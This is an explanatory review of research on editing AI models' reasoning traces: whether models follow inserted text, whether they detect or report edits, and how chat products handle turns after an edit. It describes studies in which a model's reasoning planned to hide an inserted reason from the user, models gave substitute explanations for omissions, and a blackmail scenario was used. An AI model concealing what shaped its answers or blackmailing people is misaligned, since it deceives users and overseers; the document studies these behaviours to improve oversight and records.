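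Li and colleagues also made edits much like a user's. They replaced the right answer in a trace with the title of an irrelevant passage, left all the evidence in place, and had four sizes of Qwen3 continue from the edited trace. Between 39.9% and 63.6% of answers that had been correct became wrong. In 27.5% to 41.8% of cases, the model gave exactly the inserted title. Deleting the step closest to the supporting evidence made only 5.4% to 16.3% of correct answers wrong.

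The models often copied a swapped answer, but less often than they repeated the conclusion of a complete stale trace, even when that test also included the irrelevant passages. One possible reason is that a swapped answer contradicts the steps around it, whereas every step of a stale trace supports its conclusion. Another is that the inserted title was sometimes the wrong kind of thing, such as a film where the question asked for a city. If the contradiction matters, changing the working as well as the total should make the model more likely to use the new total.

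What a model learned in training may also affect whether it follows an edit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger open-weight model that Li and colleagues tested only with separate calls, followed a stale trace in 16.1% of conflicts when the trace contained the made-up answer and in 54.4% when it contained the real one. The smaller models mostly showed the same tendency. A model is probably more likely to follow an edit that agrees with what it learned in training than one that contradicts it, although some edited passages may have left clues to the real answer.

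### Letting the model reason again

Li and colleagues tried two ways to make Qwen3-14B less likely to follow a stale reasoning trace on HotpotQA. One was an instruction to check the reasoning against the evidence, which had no benefit. The model repeated the old conclusion in 73.6% of conflicts with the instruction and 72.2% without it. This is a weak test of checking, because the model had to answer immediately after the old trace, with no room to write new reasoning.

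Starting a new round of reasoning worked far better. The researchers gave the model the current evidence and presented the old trace as notes that might be outdated or wrong. When the evidence and the trace conflicted, the model followed the evidence in 86.6% of cases and the trace in 4.4%, but it generated roughly twice as much text. Both the warning and the chance to reason again could have contributed.

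They found a similar pattern when they gave gpt-oss-20b useless evidence, let it write a trace, and then supplied the right passages. Of the HotpotQA questions it had failed with the useless evidence, the model corrected 4.1% in continuation and 32.4% in a separate call when the old trace was kept beside the right passages. With a new trace written from the right passages, it corrected about 50% with either method. If the laptop buyer adds the tax exemption to the original question but leaves the old trace unchanged, the model may well repeat $11,664.

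### Position, content and room to write

The apparent conflict between the studies is smaller once their edits are side by side.

| Edit | Position | Content | What the model writes afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten sentence, Macar and colleagues | Within the trace | Mostly doubts and questions | More reasoning, then a decision | Little change in the decision |
| Hint, Hao and colleagues | In the thinking section, before the list | Instruction | More reasoning, then a list | Item appears in 7% to 44% of answers, down from over 99% |
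| Stale trace, Li and colleagues | Immediately before the answer | Steps and a conclusion | A short answer | Model repeats the conclusion in 66% to 87% of conflicts |
| Swapped answer, Li and colleagues | Wherever the trace gave the answer | Conclusion | A short answer | Model gives the inserted answer in 28% to 42% of cases |
| Old trace as notes, Li and colleagues | After the question, in a new request | Steps and a conclusion | New reasoning, then an answer | Model repeats the conclusion in 4% of conflicts |

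Position is the best-supported factor. In the separate calls, Li and colleagues changed only the order of the trace and the evidence. Putting the trace last lowered evidence-following by 27 to 37 points for Gemma4-E4B and Qwen3-14B, and by 7 and 20 points for gpt-oss-20b. Labeling the trace as the model's own earlier reasoning did not make the models rely on it more. The experiment compares whole blocks of text, so it doesn't establish whether a changed sentence has more influence early or late within a trace.

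The kind of content probably explains most of the gap between the first two rows, since an instruction tells the model what to do and a doubt leaves that open. Both experiments used handwritten sentences and let the model reason afterwards, so neither off-policy wording nor the chance to keep reasoning can explain the gap alone. But the tasks also differ, and a model may drop Einstein from a list more readily than it gives up a plan. No experiment here inserts an instruction, a premise and a conclusion at the same point in the same problem, so the explanation based on content remains a hypothesis.

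Letting a model reason further after an edit may help or hurt its accuracy. A model that has to answer immediately can do little except repeat the last conclusion it read. If it can reason further, it can catch a wrong edit, but it can also undo a correct one. In Zhou and colleagues' preliminary trials of Deep Interaction, models often completed a corrected trace with its old wrong ending. Renewed reasoning helped in Li and colleagues' test because the evidence was right and the old trace was wrong. If the document in the context contains the mistake and the user's edit corrects it, the same procedure could restore the mistake. No study isolates the effect of further reasoning either, since the condition that added it also changed where the trace appeared and how the prompt described it.

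Whether a model follows an edit also depends on the problem's difficulty. In Jia and Mu's experiments, planted mistakes changed few answers on easy mathematics and many on hard problems. The laptop calculation is easy enough for a current model to redo, so an arithmetic error in an edit might not affect its answer. A false statement about the organization's tax status probably would, because nothing else in the conversation contradicts it.

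### Helpful and harmful edits

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) tested both correct and corrupted reasoning in a model that controls a simulated robot arm and writes a short reasoning text before each burst of movement. The model normally succeeded 97.3% of the time on ten tasks. When the researchers changed the objects named in the instruction, for example from "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box", success fell to 11.5%. With the instruction still altered, supplying the reasoning that the model would have written from the correct instruction raised success by 47.8 points, to 59.3%. With a correct instruction, changing the objects in the reasoning lowered success by 20.8 points, to 76.5%.

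A model that follows a user's correction because its later output depends on the trace will therefore also follow many of the user's mistakes. Trinh and colleagues expected the correct reasoning to restore nearly all of the lost performance, but success stayed 38 points below normal, so the wrong instruction probably still had some influence. Their software also replaced the reasoning before every burst of movement, a much more persistent edit than changing one sentence in a chat.

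### What the laptop buyer could expect

If the buyer inserts "Wait, is this right?" after the tax step, the model will probably react, but the buyer can't count on a particular correction. The model might remove the tax, check the multiplication, or confirm the same total.

Judging by the list experiment, the model is more likely to follow an instruction such as "I must leave out sales tax." But that experiment used the easiest task, and the model would be just as likely to follow the instruction if the organization did owe tax.

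Changing the premise to "no sales tax applies" is closer to what most users want, but the main experiments here provide little direct evidence about it. In Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's chains of invented facts, editing a stated link usually changed the answer, which is the best sign that this kind of edit can work. If the old total stays at the end of the laptop trace, though, a model that answers immediately may copy $11,664. Deleting everything after the new premise and letting the model recalculate avoids this.

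If the model has to answer immediately, replacing the total with $10,800 would often be enough to make it give that figure, especially if the buyer also changes the calculation. The model might still add tax to the monitors, however. It could also repeat a mistyped total just as easily.

The effect of all these edits depends on where the interface puts the edited text. In Li and colleagues' tests, moving the same trace from the thinking section to a new message changed which source the model followed. Hippo and Deep Interaction also differ in where they put the text, so the same edit could produce different answers in each.

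### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The most direct test of the apparent conflict would be to swap the two kinds of sentence, inserting a handwritten "I must not threaten Kyle" into the blackmail traces and a mild "But is Einstein the right choice?" into the list traces. If the instruction sharply reduced blackmail and the doubt left Einstein on the list, the content of the sentences would be the better explanation. If the instruction had almost no effect on blackmail, the scenario would be the more likely explanation, since handwritten instructions already work in lists.

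Testing the other explanations would take a larger experiment on problems with known answers. Each edit would point to one specific alternative answer, and researchers would vary four things independently:

- whether the edit is an instruction, a premise or a conclusion
- whether its wording is handwritten or resampled, with the same meaning
- whether it comes early in the trace or at the end
- whether the model answers immediately or reasons further

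Half the edits should be correct and half wrong, because a method that makes models follow edits more often is useful only if users' edits are usually right. The researchers would also need runs with a harmless paraphrase in the same place, to measure how often the answer changes when the step's meaning doesn't. Resampling can't supply a sentence that the model never writes, so the experiment would need problems on which the model sometimes reaches each of the alternative answers by itself. If wording determines whether the model follows an edit, it should follow resampled edits more often than handwritten ones at every position. If the deciding factor is instead how much the model can write after the edit, it should follow wrong conclusions when it answers immediately and reject them when it can reason again.

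## Does the model notice or report the edit?

Suppose the laptop buyer changes the tax step to "no sales tax applies", and a colleague later asks the model why it left out sales tax. The accurate answer is that the buyer rewrote the model's reasoning. But the edited trace doesn't mark which words are the buyer's, so the model can only judge whether the text looks wrong. If it doesn't notice the edit, it could still truthfully point to the step that led to the untaxed total.

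Some researchers have tested whether a model can tell that someone changed its earlier output, and others have tested whether the model mentions the changed text when it explains its answer.

### Detecting a changed trace

*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested four large open-weight models: gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. The models worked on 198 graduate-level science questions, 200 questions from the broad multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro and 30 competition mathematics problems. The researchers changed a random half of the reasoning traces, put each trace into the model's thinking section and checked whether the model showed signs of noticing a change. Guessing whether a trace had been changed would be right 50% of the time.

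Across their experiments they used six kinds of change:

- inserting one irrelevant sentence
- deleting one step
- deleting the second half of the trace
- paraphrasing one step
- paraphrasing all the text supplied
- replacing the trace with another model's trace for the same problem

Without a warning, the models never commented on the changes, so they performed at chance. When the researchers told them that someone might have modified the trace, accuracy rose modestly, but many results were still statistically indistinguishable from guessing. These included most results on the science and MMLU-Pro questions, even when the whole second half of the trace was missing.

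The models' accuracy was usually similar or lower when they had to flag anything suspicious while still reasoning. In this test, they received the first half of a trace, which might have been changed, and had to finish it.

Napa and colleagues build on an informal study by Cywiński and colleagues (2025), *Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering*, which tested DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on mathematics problems. Those models also rarely flagged edits, but they more often noticed edits that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision. Users who correct a trace usually want to affect a decision, so models may notice these corrections more often than other edits.

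The four models were about as good at spotting changes to another model's traces as to their own. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models rely on a general sense of what looks odd in reasoning, and they call the result strong evidence against models having self-awareness about their own reasoning. The comparison is too small to be strong evidence, because with 200 questions in each condition it could easily miss an advantage of less than about 10 percentage points on a model's own traces.

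### Finding the changed step

Napa and colleagues also told the models how their trace had been changed and asked them to locate the change. On the MMLU-Pro questions, accuracy was in the low single digits for a deleted or paraphrased step. For an inserted sentence, accuracy ranged from 42.5% for gpt-oss-120b to 89.5% for Qwen3-235B.

The inserted sentence, always the same one about the Amazon rainforest and the global climate, is hard to miss in a problem about probability. In a related detection test, the researchers replaced it with a sentence that concerned the problem but did not follow from the previous step, and every model's accuracy fell below chance.

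In the few cases where models detected subtler changes, they noticed inconsistencies in the trace. Kimi K2.5 found a deletion because the trace discussed answer options A to G and then skipped to I. It found a paraphrase because every other option had an explanation beginning "This means". Qwen3-235B flagged a replaced trace because the trace's reasoning supported one option but its conclusion named another. A model can also contradict itself in this way without any edit, so a trace that looks edited may simply be wrong.

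The buyer's "no sales tax applies" is short, relevant and written in the style of the steps around it, so these models would probably not notice the edit. If the buyer forgot to remove the $11,664 below it, the models might notice the contradiction, but they could mistake it for their own arithmetic error.

### Inserted text in closed models

Outsiders can't insert text into the hidden reasoning of the main closed models, so Napa and colleagues left those models out. In the nearest substitute for such a test, *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Mahajan and colleagues inserted text where the providers' interfaces still allowed it. They asked about harmless preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games, because a model may disown a harmful statement merely for being harmful. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it chose the same option in all seven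 wordings. They then inserted text favoring the other option and later asked the model whether someone else had written any of its earlier output.

Claude Opus 4.5 missed most insertions, flagging 35% of those that looked like unfinished reasoning and 9% of those that were complete earlier replies. It never flagged unedited text.

Detection depended heavily on how the question was worded. With the most effective prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 95% of the inserted reasoning, so the 35% figure applies to only one way of asking. Warning models before they answered also raised detection, but it led them to flag untouched text too. The "reasoning" in this test was visible text between thinking tags in the reply, and results might differ for Claude's hidden reasoning.

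Wang and colleagues also recorded whether the model's final answer went back to its usual preference. Noticing an insertion and resisting it often came apart:

| Text inserted into Claude Opus 4.5's output | Flagged it but followed it | Did not flag it but went back to the usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| The start of a reply | 28% | 12% |
| A complete earlier reply | 4% | 28% |

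A user therefore can't judge whether a model noticed an edit by whether it followed the edit. Noticing and following also depend on different features of the text. When a different model reworded the inserted reasoning, Claude models flagged it much more often but followed it about as readily as before. Whether a model went back to its usual answer depended mainly on whether the inserted text argued against that answer.

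In longer agent transcripts, models used cues that have little to do with authorship. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim software work as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing almost all of the software transcripts, including most of its own successful ones. In another case, the testing software had added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a reason for its verdict. An interface that leaves traces in an edited conversation could similarly make a model suspect the edit.

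Wang and colleagues then replaced one assistant reply in ordinary conversations and asked fourteen models to judge whether a reply was original. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. But when asked only to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. In one example, the inserted reply boasted of committing fraud, and Claude Opus 4.5 objected that it would not say such things, a reason to object that a model would not have if the edit were a mild correction to a sum.

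### Words placed in a model's mouth

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, looked inside Claude models to find out how a model that keeps nothing between turns could recognize its own words. The model read a sentence and had to give the word that came to mind, but Lindsey forced its answer to be a random word. In the next turn, Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models typically called it an accident.

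Lindsey then added the pattern of internal activity representing the forced word to the model's hidden states at the sentence before that word. Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often and made up a reason for having thought of it. In one case, where the word was "bread", the reason was so strange that the model withdrew it. In another, it confidently gave a plausible reason.

The test covered 50 pairs of sentences and words and included a control that used the pattern for an unrelated word, to check whether the disturbance alone caused the effect. Adding the matching pattern after the forced word, at the question about intent, had no similar effect. The model's answer about intent therefore seems to depend partly on whether its earlier states already pointed toward the word. The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in the other models.

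A model's internal states before an edit still reflect what it was likely to write next. A random word conflicts with those states, but a correction the model might well have made itself does not. If models also use this conflict to detect edits in reasoning traces, users' most sensible corrections should be the hardest to notice, and rewriting the earlier steps to lead up to a correction should make it harder still. Lindsey's experiment used single words in replies, so both predictions need to be tested on reasoning traces.

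A model can also react to foreign text without reporting it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain open-weight models are about the next token, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵥ log pᵥ

where pᵥ is the probability of token v. H is low when the model strongly favors one continuation. Five models each read answers to the same 20 prompts, and each was less uncertain on its own answers than on any other model's. The gap was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and clear in those with about 70 billion. Part of the cause is an internal signal of how surprising the latest token was, which raises or lowers the model's uncertainty about what comes next.

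When Asvin G. and Lindsey asked models whether someone else had written part of their response, the models could tell, but they used a separate mechanism that became active only just before they answered. This may be why the models in Wang and colleagues' tests could often identify a replaced reply when asked but almost never mentioned it unprompted. It doesn't explain why the models in Napa and colleagues' tests did so poorly on traces written entirely by another model. The uncertainty signal may be weaker in reasoning traces, or it may be present without affecting what the model reports.

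Related experiments add concepts directly to a model's internal states without changing the text. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that open-weight models detect these additions at moderate rates with no false alarms, and that the ability comes from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that models can detect that something is off even when they can't reliably identify it, and that they then invent the content. A model asked what somebody changed in its earlier reasoning could also invent an answer.

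### Asked why Einstein is missing

A model can explain a changed answer by naming the text that changed it, even if it doesn't detect the edit. Hao and colleagues tested whether models do this in a second experiment. They inserted hints that removed an expected item, such as Einstein, from most of the models' lists, then asked why the model hadn't mentioned it. The table shows how often each model gave the inserted reason.

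| Model | Extreme reason (hatred of humans) | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |

In the other cases, the models gave an unrelated or vague reason, such as wanting a range of fields or Einstein having done his main work too early in the century. A language model classified the answers, and its labels matched the majority vote of three human annotators on 93.6% of a sample of 500.

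The rates varied widely between requests. Qwen3-235B disclosed the plausible reason in 16% of its answers to one request and 99% to another, so an average is of little use for predicting what will happen in a particular conversation.

DeepSeek-R1's 35.3% may also understate its candor. Hao and colleagues report asking the question after all 30,000 edited answers, although they describe the method as asking it only when a list left the item out. With plausible hints, 43.6% of DeepSeek-R1's lists still included the item, so the question makes no sense for them. If all the disclosures came from lists that omitted the item, the model gave the inserted reason for about 63% of its omissions. The same correction hardly changes the figures for extreme reasons.

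The models may not always have had the inserted reason in their context, because Qwen3's chat template drops old reasoning by default and Hao and colleagues don't state how they handled this in the main experiment. In a case study, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about the follow-up question refers to its earlier decision to exclude Einstein and the motive for it, so the old trace was evidently in the context there. In the main experiment, a model would seldom guess that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name, so Qwen3-235B could hardly have reached 70.9% unless the inserted reason was usually in its context, either in the old trace or in a reply that repeated it. Even Qwen3-8B disclosed the reason in 80% of its answers to one request. Missing traces therefore probably don't explain most of the failures to disclose the reason, but a clear statement of what the context contained would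 settle the question.

### Whether "concealment" is the right word

Hao and colleagues write that the models conceal the influence of the inserted text. Their best evidence is the case study, where DeepSeek-R1's reasoning refers to the hateful reason, rules out revealing it, plans an academic-sounding substitute and includes the line "the user must never know". This trace counts as concealment if the term means having a reason available, identifying it as the cause and giving a different one, regardless of who wrote the original reason.

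But the researchers had supplied much of this scenario. The system prompt told the model that its thinking section was private and that users couldn't see it without permission. The inserted text described the omission as the model's "own decision". A model that continues in character from that text will not reveal the reason. In a second sample with the same set-up, the model's follow-up reasoning never mentions hatred or a secret. The model treats the omission as a deliberate provocation that it now has to defend.

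The disclosure rates don't justify using the word for the thousands of other answers. A model asked why it left someone off a list can always produce a reasonable-sounding criterion, and it may do so without consulting the old trace. Hao and colleagues looked for signs of intent inside Qwen3-8B and found that its internal activity during the follow-up answers aligned with a direction associated with sycophancy. The highest correlation among the 50 requests was 0.56, compared with 0.41 for dishonesty. However, they didn't compare these results with explanations from unedited conversations, which might look just as sycophantic. The researchers also use the term "non-disclosure", which describes the result without assuming a motive.

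Non-disclosure also occurs when the reasoning trace has not been edited. When Hao and colleagues put the hateful instruction about Abraham Lincoln in the system prompt, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned it, but its answer to the user attributed the choice of presidents to their effect on borders and government. When the instruction was in the user's message, the answer acknowledged that the user had asked for the omission. These are single examples, but they suggest that the model withheld material it treated as private, wherever that material came from.

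Another problem with the scoring is that an answer counts as disclosure only if the model presents the inserted reason as part of its own decision. The most accurate answer, such as "I left Einstein out because of a line in my reasoning that I don't think I wrote," could therefore fail. An answer that passes identifies the cause but wrongly attributes it to the model. In the laptop conversation, "I left out sales tax because I determined that none applied" would pass, even though the buyer made that judgment.

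### What a user can infer from an explanation

If the buyer's colleague asks about the missing tax and the model doesn't mention an edit, that is almost no evidence that the trace is original. Open-weight models rarely mention an edit without being asked, and the closed models in Wang and colleagues' tests rarely did either.

If the model cites the exemption, the colleague learns that the exemption is in the context and may have affected the total, but not whether the model worked it out. A confident account of how the model did so would be no better evidence, since Claude Opus 4.1 gave such an account for a word that Lindsey had chosen at random.

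When a model objects to a specific passage without being asked, the objection is worth checking, because such objections are rare and someone can compare the passage with a saved original. A "yes" to "Did someone edit this?" is weaker evidence, because the question can make models suspicious of unedited text. In either case, the model may have found an ordinary mistake rather than an edit.

Software can do better than any of this by keeping the original and recording who changed what. It could also put a short note in the context saying that the user replaced the tax step. The model could then report the edit like any other fact it has read. The note might change how readily the model follows the edit, so a developer would need to test it first.

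### What tests on closed models would add

Napa and colleagues suspect that the closed frontier models are the best at detecting changes to their reasoning. Wang and colleagues' results with Claude Opus 4.5 make that plausible, but Opus 4.5 is an older model, and the test used a visible imitation of its reasoning. The models' developers, or evaluators they give access to, could insert text into the hidden reasoning and see whether the 35% figure rises or falls.

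Such a test should include edits that users would make. Napa and colleagues' rainforest sentence is too easy to spot, and Hao and colleagues' expressions of hatred give a model reasons not to mention them that wouldn't apply to a tax correction. A better set would contain accurate corrections, mistaken ones, harmless paraphrases and untouched traces, with and without a warning. Researchers should score each follow-up answer separately on whether it names the text that changed the result and whether it names who wrote that text. They should also confirm that the old trace is still in the context.

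How often a model flags mistaken edits compared with correct ones would matter most to users. Flagging mistaken edits far more often would protect users from their own errors. If a model flags both equally often, getting better at detecting edits could also make it harder to correct.

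## What should happen to the turns after an edit?

After the buyer corrects the tax step in turn 1, the reply in turn 2 still gives $3,336 as the money left. How the software handles that stale reply affects the next answer and whether a colleague can later work out how the conversation reached it.

None of the experiments so far compares ways of handling later turns after a user's correction. The best evidence is how existing products handle those turns, and most of those products run on closed models.

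### Four ways to treat the old replies

Suppose the buyer uses an open-weight model that keeps old reasoning traces in its context. After turn 2, the buyer changes the tax step to "no sales tax applies", then asks about five monitors for $4,000. The interface could keep the later text, regenerate it, start a branch at the edit, or leave the history unchanged and let the buyer add a visible correction at the end. The answers in the table follow from the arithmetic and are not experimental results.

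| Treatment | What the model reads before the monitor question | Likely answer | Cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep later turns | Edited step, then $11,664 and $3,336 | No, $664 short | No new output | The model works from the old remainder |
| Regenerate them | Edited step, then $10,800 and $4,200 | Yes, with $200 left | New output for every later turn | Good replies change, and an agent may repeat actions |
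| Start a branch | Edited step and $10,800 | Yes, with $200 left | The buyer repeats any later questions that still matter | Two conversations give different totals |
| Add a correction | The original history, then the correction | Yes, if the model acts on the correction | One more message and a longer context | The model reuses $3,336 or adds the tax again |

Keeping the old replies takes the least work but is the worst option here. The model's context then contains a statement that no tax applies, followed by two replies that include tax. If the model works through the problem again, it may detect that $15,000 minus $10,800 isn't $3,336, but the easiest way to answer is to compare $4,000 with the latest remainder. The buyer could easily correct the two figures by hand, but in a long conversation someone would have to find every number and recommendation affected by the wrong total.

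Regeneration produces later turns that follow from the correction, but an earlier edit requires more computation. Correcting turn m of an n-turn conversation means generating n − m + 1 turns, so an edit to turn 3 of 30 requires 28 new ones. The model also rewrites replies unrelated to the correction, and some may get worse because its output varies between runs.

Replaying the buyer's own messages can cause problems too. If one of them was "Find me monitors for under $3,336", replaying it brings back the old figure as an instruction. An agent might also send a supplier a second request for a quote, unless the software reuses the recorded tool results.

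A branch leaves out the stale replies because it starts before them. The buyer can ask about the monitors immediately, and the original conversation still shows what the model first said. But the branch also leaves out anything useful that came after the edited point, and a colleague who opens the original may never learn that there is a corrected version.

For the last treatment, the buyer might write, "We're exempt from sales tax, so recalculate the total and what's left." Because the buyer states the exemption, it clearly covers the monitors too, whereas with the other treatments the model could still tax them. But the wrong answers stay in the context, as they did in Jiang and colleagues' tests, where models often failed to use good feedback.

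In a conversation this short, the best choice is probably to start a branch and state the exemption there in a message. The buyer loses one reply, and the wrong figures stay out of the model's context. After fifty turns of useful work, it is better to try adding a correction at the end first, since the buyer can still branch if the correction doesn't work.

### Products that lock, branch or rewind

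Zhou and colleagues ran into this problem when they turned Deep Interaction into a product. In an appendix, they ask whether editing a trace from three rounds back could create a paradox in which later results influence earlier steps. They avoid the question by locking each trace once the user has edited it or a new round has begun.

The paradox comes mostly from not knowing when the edit was made. If a buyer rewrites the turn 1 trace after turn 2, turn 1 will contain something nobody had said at that point. Recording when the edit was made would clear up the confusion. The lock does prevent stale turns, because users can edit only the latest trace, which has no turns after it. But the laptop buyer remembers the exemption after turn 2, when the step that added the tax is already locked, so the buyer can't correct it.

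If the buyer edited the turn 2 trace instead, the software would drop the earlier dialogue and give the model only the turn 2 question and the edited trace. Zhou and colleagues assume that the trace already contains whatever mattered earlier, and that users will fill any gaps. Here the budget would be missing, because the buyer gave the $15,000 figure in turn 1, asked only how much was left in turn 2, and the software masks numbers outside the edited passage. Unless the buyer types $15,000 into the edit, the model may not have the figure it needs to calculate what is left.

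The published algorithm then adds the new trace and answer to the history and leaves out the faulty pair. This keeps the mistake out of later turns, but it also hides it from a colleague reading that history.

Some chat products use branches, although their editing features apply to the user's messages, not the model's reasoning. Optimizely's *Manage a conversation in Opal Chat* says that editing a sent message creates a branch and that the user can return to the original wording and its first response. According to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just quietly rolled out a game-changing upgrade*, since September 2025 ChatGPT has let users start a new chat from any message while leaving the original chat intact.

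Access to older versions in ChatGPT seems to have changed several times. The evidence is a set of complaints on OpenAI's user forum, which may not describe every account or the current version:

- *Cannot Edit Old Messages Or Reroll Responses*, from the period of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, describes a lock like Deep Interaction's. The user could edit a message only until they sent the next one.
- *Restore the Ability to Use Version Arrows in ChatGPT*, from about September 2026, objects to the loss of arrows for switching between versions inside one chat. Continuing from an older version now required a new chat, and temporary chats had no versions at all. The user had relied on the arrows for tasks such as discussing the chapters of a book separately within one chat.
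- In *Restore edit message history in ChatGPT*, a user could see only the latest version of each edited message, and felt that their work had been "overwritten or deleted without my consent".

*Conversation rewound after editing a prompt* reports that about 300 later messages disappeared from a conversation after a user edited an early message on a phone. Search still found them, and ChatGPT's saved memories still referred to them. This is one person's unconfirmed report, but it shows how a product can hide a turn without removing its influence. If a product had saved "$3,336 left in the equipment budget" as a memory, the figure could return in a branch that no longer contains the original turn.

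Claude Code has to keep a conversation consistent with a set of files. It saves a checkpoint at each user prompt, and users can restore the conversation, the code or both. Restoring only the code creates stale turns, because the model still reads its descriptions of changes that no longer exist. File rewinding in Anthropic's developer kit always has this effect because it doesn't rewind the conversation. Restoring only the conversation leaves changes in the files that the model no longer has a record of.

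Rewinding a conversation also may not undo what the agent did outside it. When Claude Code rewinds, it doesn't undo changes that shell commands made to files, and it usually doesn't undo those made by subagents, the helper agents it starts. The problem would be harder for an agent buying laptops, because rewinding its conversation wouldn't cancel an order.

Claude Code preserves the record of a conversation better than it handles these side effects. Its branch command preserves the original session. When a user has it summarize part of a conversation, it puts a marker where the old messages were and keeps the originals in the transcript. An interface for editing reasoning traces could use the same kind of marker.

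### What the server changes out of sight

The model's context can also change when nobody has edited the displayed history. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that clears old tool results or reasoning on the server before the conversation reaches Claude, while the application keeps the complete version. A user scrolling back could see a price list that is no longer in Claude's context.

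Anthropic's server clears tool results only if the developer turns this feature on. By default, clearing starts when the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent tool uses. Claude sees a placeholder where each cleared result was. Anthropic mentions no placeholder for cleared reasoning. It says that on older models, which drop earlier reasoning automatically, the server processes the conversation "as if the thinking blocks were never there".

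By default, newer Claude models keep reasoning from all turns, while older ones keep it only from the last. The same saved conversation can therefore produce different contexts on Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5. In November 2025, Anthropic gave the last turn as the default for every model it then listed. A log that records only "default settings" isn't enough to determine what was in the model's context.

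This kind of clearing also leaves stale reasoning in place. On several recent models, Anthropic guarantees that its own clearing never invalidates later thinking blocks, even though Claude may have written them with the cleared material in its context. That is reasonable when the material was correct and merely took up space, but it doesn't remove the effects of a wrong premise.

Anthropic's memory tool could even preserve the mistake. Before the server clears anything, Claude gets a warning to save important information to its memory files, and it might include the wrong remainder.

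Anthropic's advice is much stricter for sensitive material. A developer who removes secrets, personal data or injected text (text an outsider has planted to manipulate the model) should also remove every thinking block after the point where that material first appears. Anthropic doesn't explain the rule there, but encryption is enough to justify it. The developer can't read the blocks to see which ones repeat a password, so removing them all is safest.

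The advice covers only reasoning. A later reply can also repeat the password, so the developer has to search the replies separately. If the buyer's application followed the same rule for the wrong tax premise, it would remove the later reasoning but leave $3,336 in the turn 2 reply.

Anthropic reports these changes to developers. When the server drops thinking blocks that fail the prefix check, the response lists them. Context editing reports totals, such as 15,000 tokens of reasoning cleared from three turns. A user learns of either change only if the application displays it.

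A shared copy can also leave out parts of the context. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), a shared snapshot of a chat with its coding agent, Codex, omits tool calls and shell input and output. This protects private information, but a colleague may read the agent's conclusion without seeing the results that led to it.

### What an accurate record needs

*Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) provides a formal starting point. It defines a conversation as a sequence of messages S = ⟨m₁, …, mₙ⟩. Each message has a role, its content and optional metadata, such as the time and the model's name. A checkpoint is a snapshot that nobody can change:

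C = (id, parent, S, t), with id = hash(S)

Here *parent* is the checkpoint it came from and t is the time. The hash is a short fingerprint computed from the text, so a changed conversation gets a different one. A branch keeps everything in the checkpoint and adds new messages Δ after it:

S_B = S_C ⊕ Δ

To correct the tax step, the software could return to the checkpoint containing only the buyer's first question and add the model's edited message as the first item in Δ. The old branch would remain, and the fingerprints would differ. But the edited message would still have the role "assistant", and the metadata the paper names has no entry for an editor. Someone comparing the branches could find the changed words without learning that the buyer wrote them.

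An accurate record needs at least five things. For the laptop edit with the old replies kept, they would be:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original text | "add 8% sales tax" |
| Edited text | "no sales tax applies" |
| Author of the change | The buyer |
| Time of the change | After turn 2, before turn 3 |
| What the model read at each later turn | Turn 2: the original step. Turn 3: the edited step and both old replies |

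The record has to identify the author of each passage, because the model wrote most of the edited trace and the buyer wrote four words of it. When the author is a model, the record should also specify which one. Anthropic offers developers a tool that replaces a long conversation history with a summary, which a cheaper model can write. In Anthropic's example, the summary then appears as an ordinary assistant message, so the role alone doesn't show which model wrote it.

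The last item is the most useful for consistency, because software could use it to find stale turns automatically. Let Rₖ be the text the model read when it produced turn k, and let Hₖ be the text that the current history would supply at the same point, with the same model and settings. Turn k is stale if

Rₖ ≠ Hₖ

For turn 2, R₂ contains the tax step and H₂ doesn't, so the software could put a warning beside $3,336. This proposal still needs testing. It would also flag too many turns, because even fixing a spelling mistake in turn 1 makes every later turn stale by this definition.

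Many stale turns may be harmless. In the Turn Surgery experiments, replacing one earlier reply usually left the final score unchanged. A more selective tool could regenerate only the turns that depended on the edited text. It might search for figures derived from the old total, or have a model judge which replies used that total. Both methods are untested too, and a missed dependency would leave a wrong answer without warning.

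Storing every context in full would take a lot of space, because each request repeats the conversation so far. The software could instead save each version of a message once and record which versions went into each request. For an open-weight model on the developer's own server, that would be enough to reconstruct the context, provided the log also includes the chat template and settings. With a closed model, the developer can log the request, the model and the server's report of what it dropped, but only the provider can record the exact text the model received.

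The interface could show who wrote each part, for example by coloring the buyer's words differently from the model's. A reader would then see that the exemption came from a person. Such labeling doesn't affect the model unless the software also puts it in the context. Designers would still need to test whether it helps people judge an answer.

### Risks that a good record leaves

A complete record would prevent the colleague from attributing the buyer's judgment about tax to the model. It would make a mistaken edit reversible within the conversation. It would also show when the edit was made, which deals with Zhou and colleagues' paradox. Models rarely mention edits unless asked, so the record would provide evidence of the edit when the model might not.

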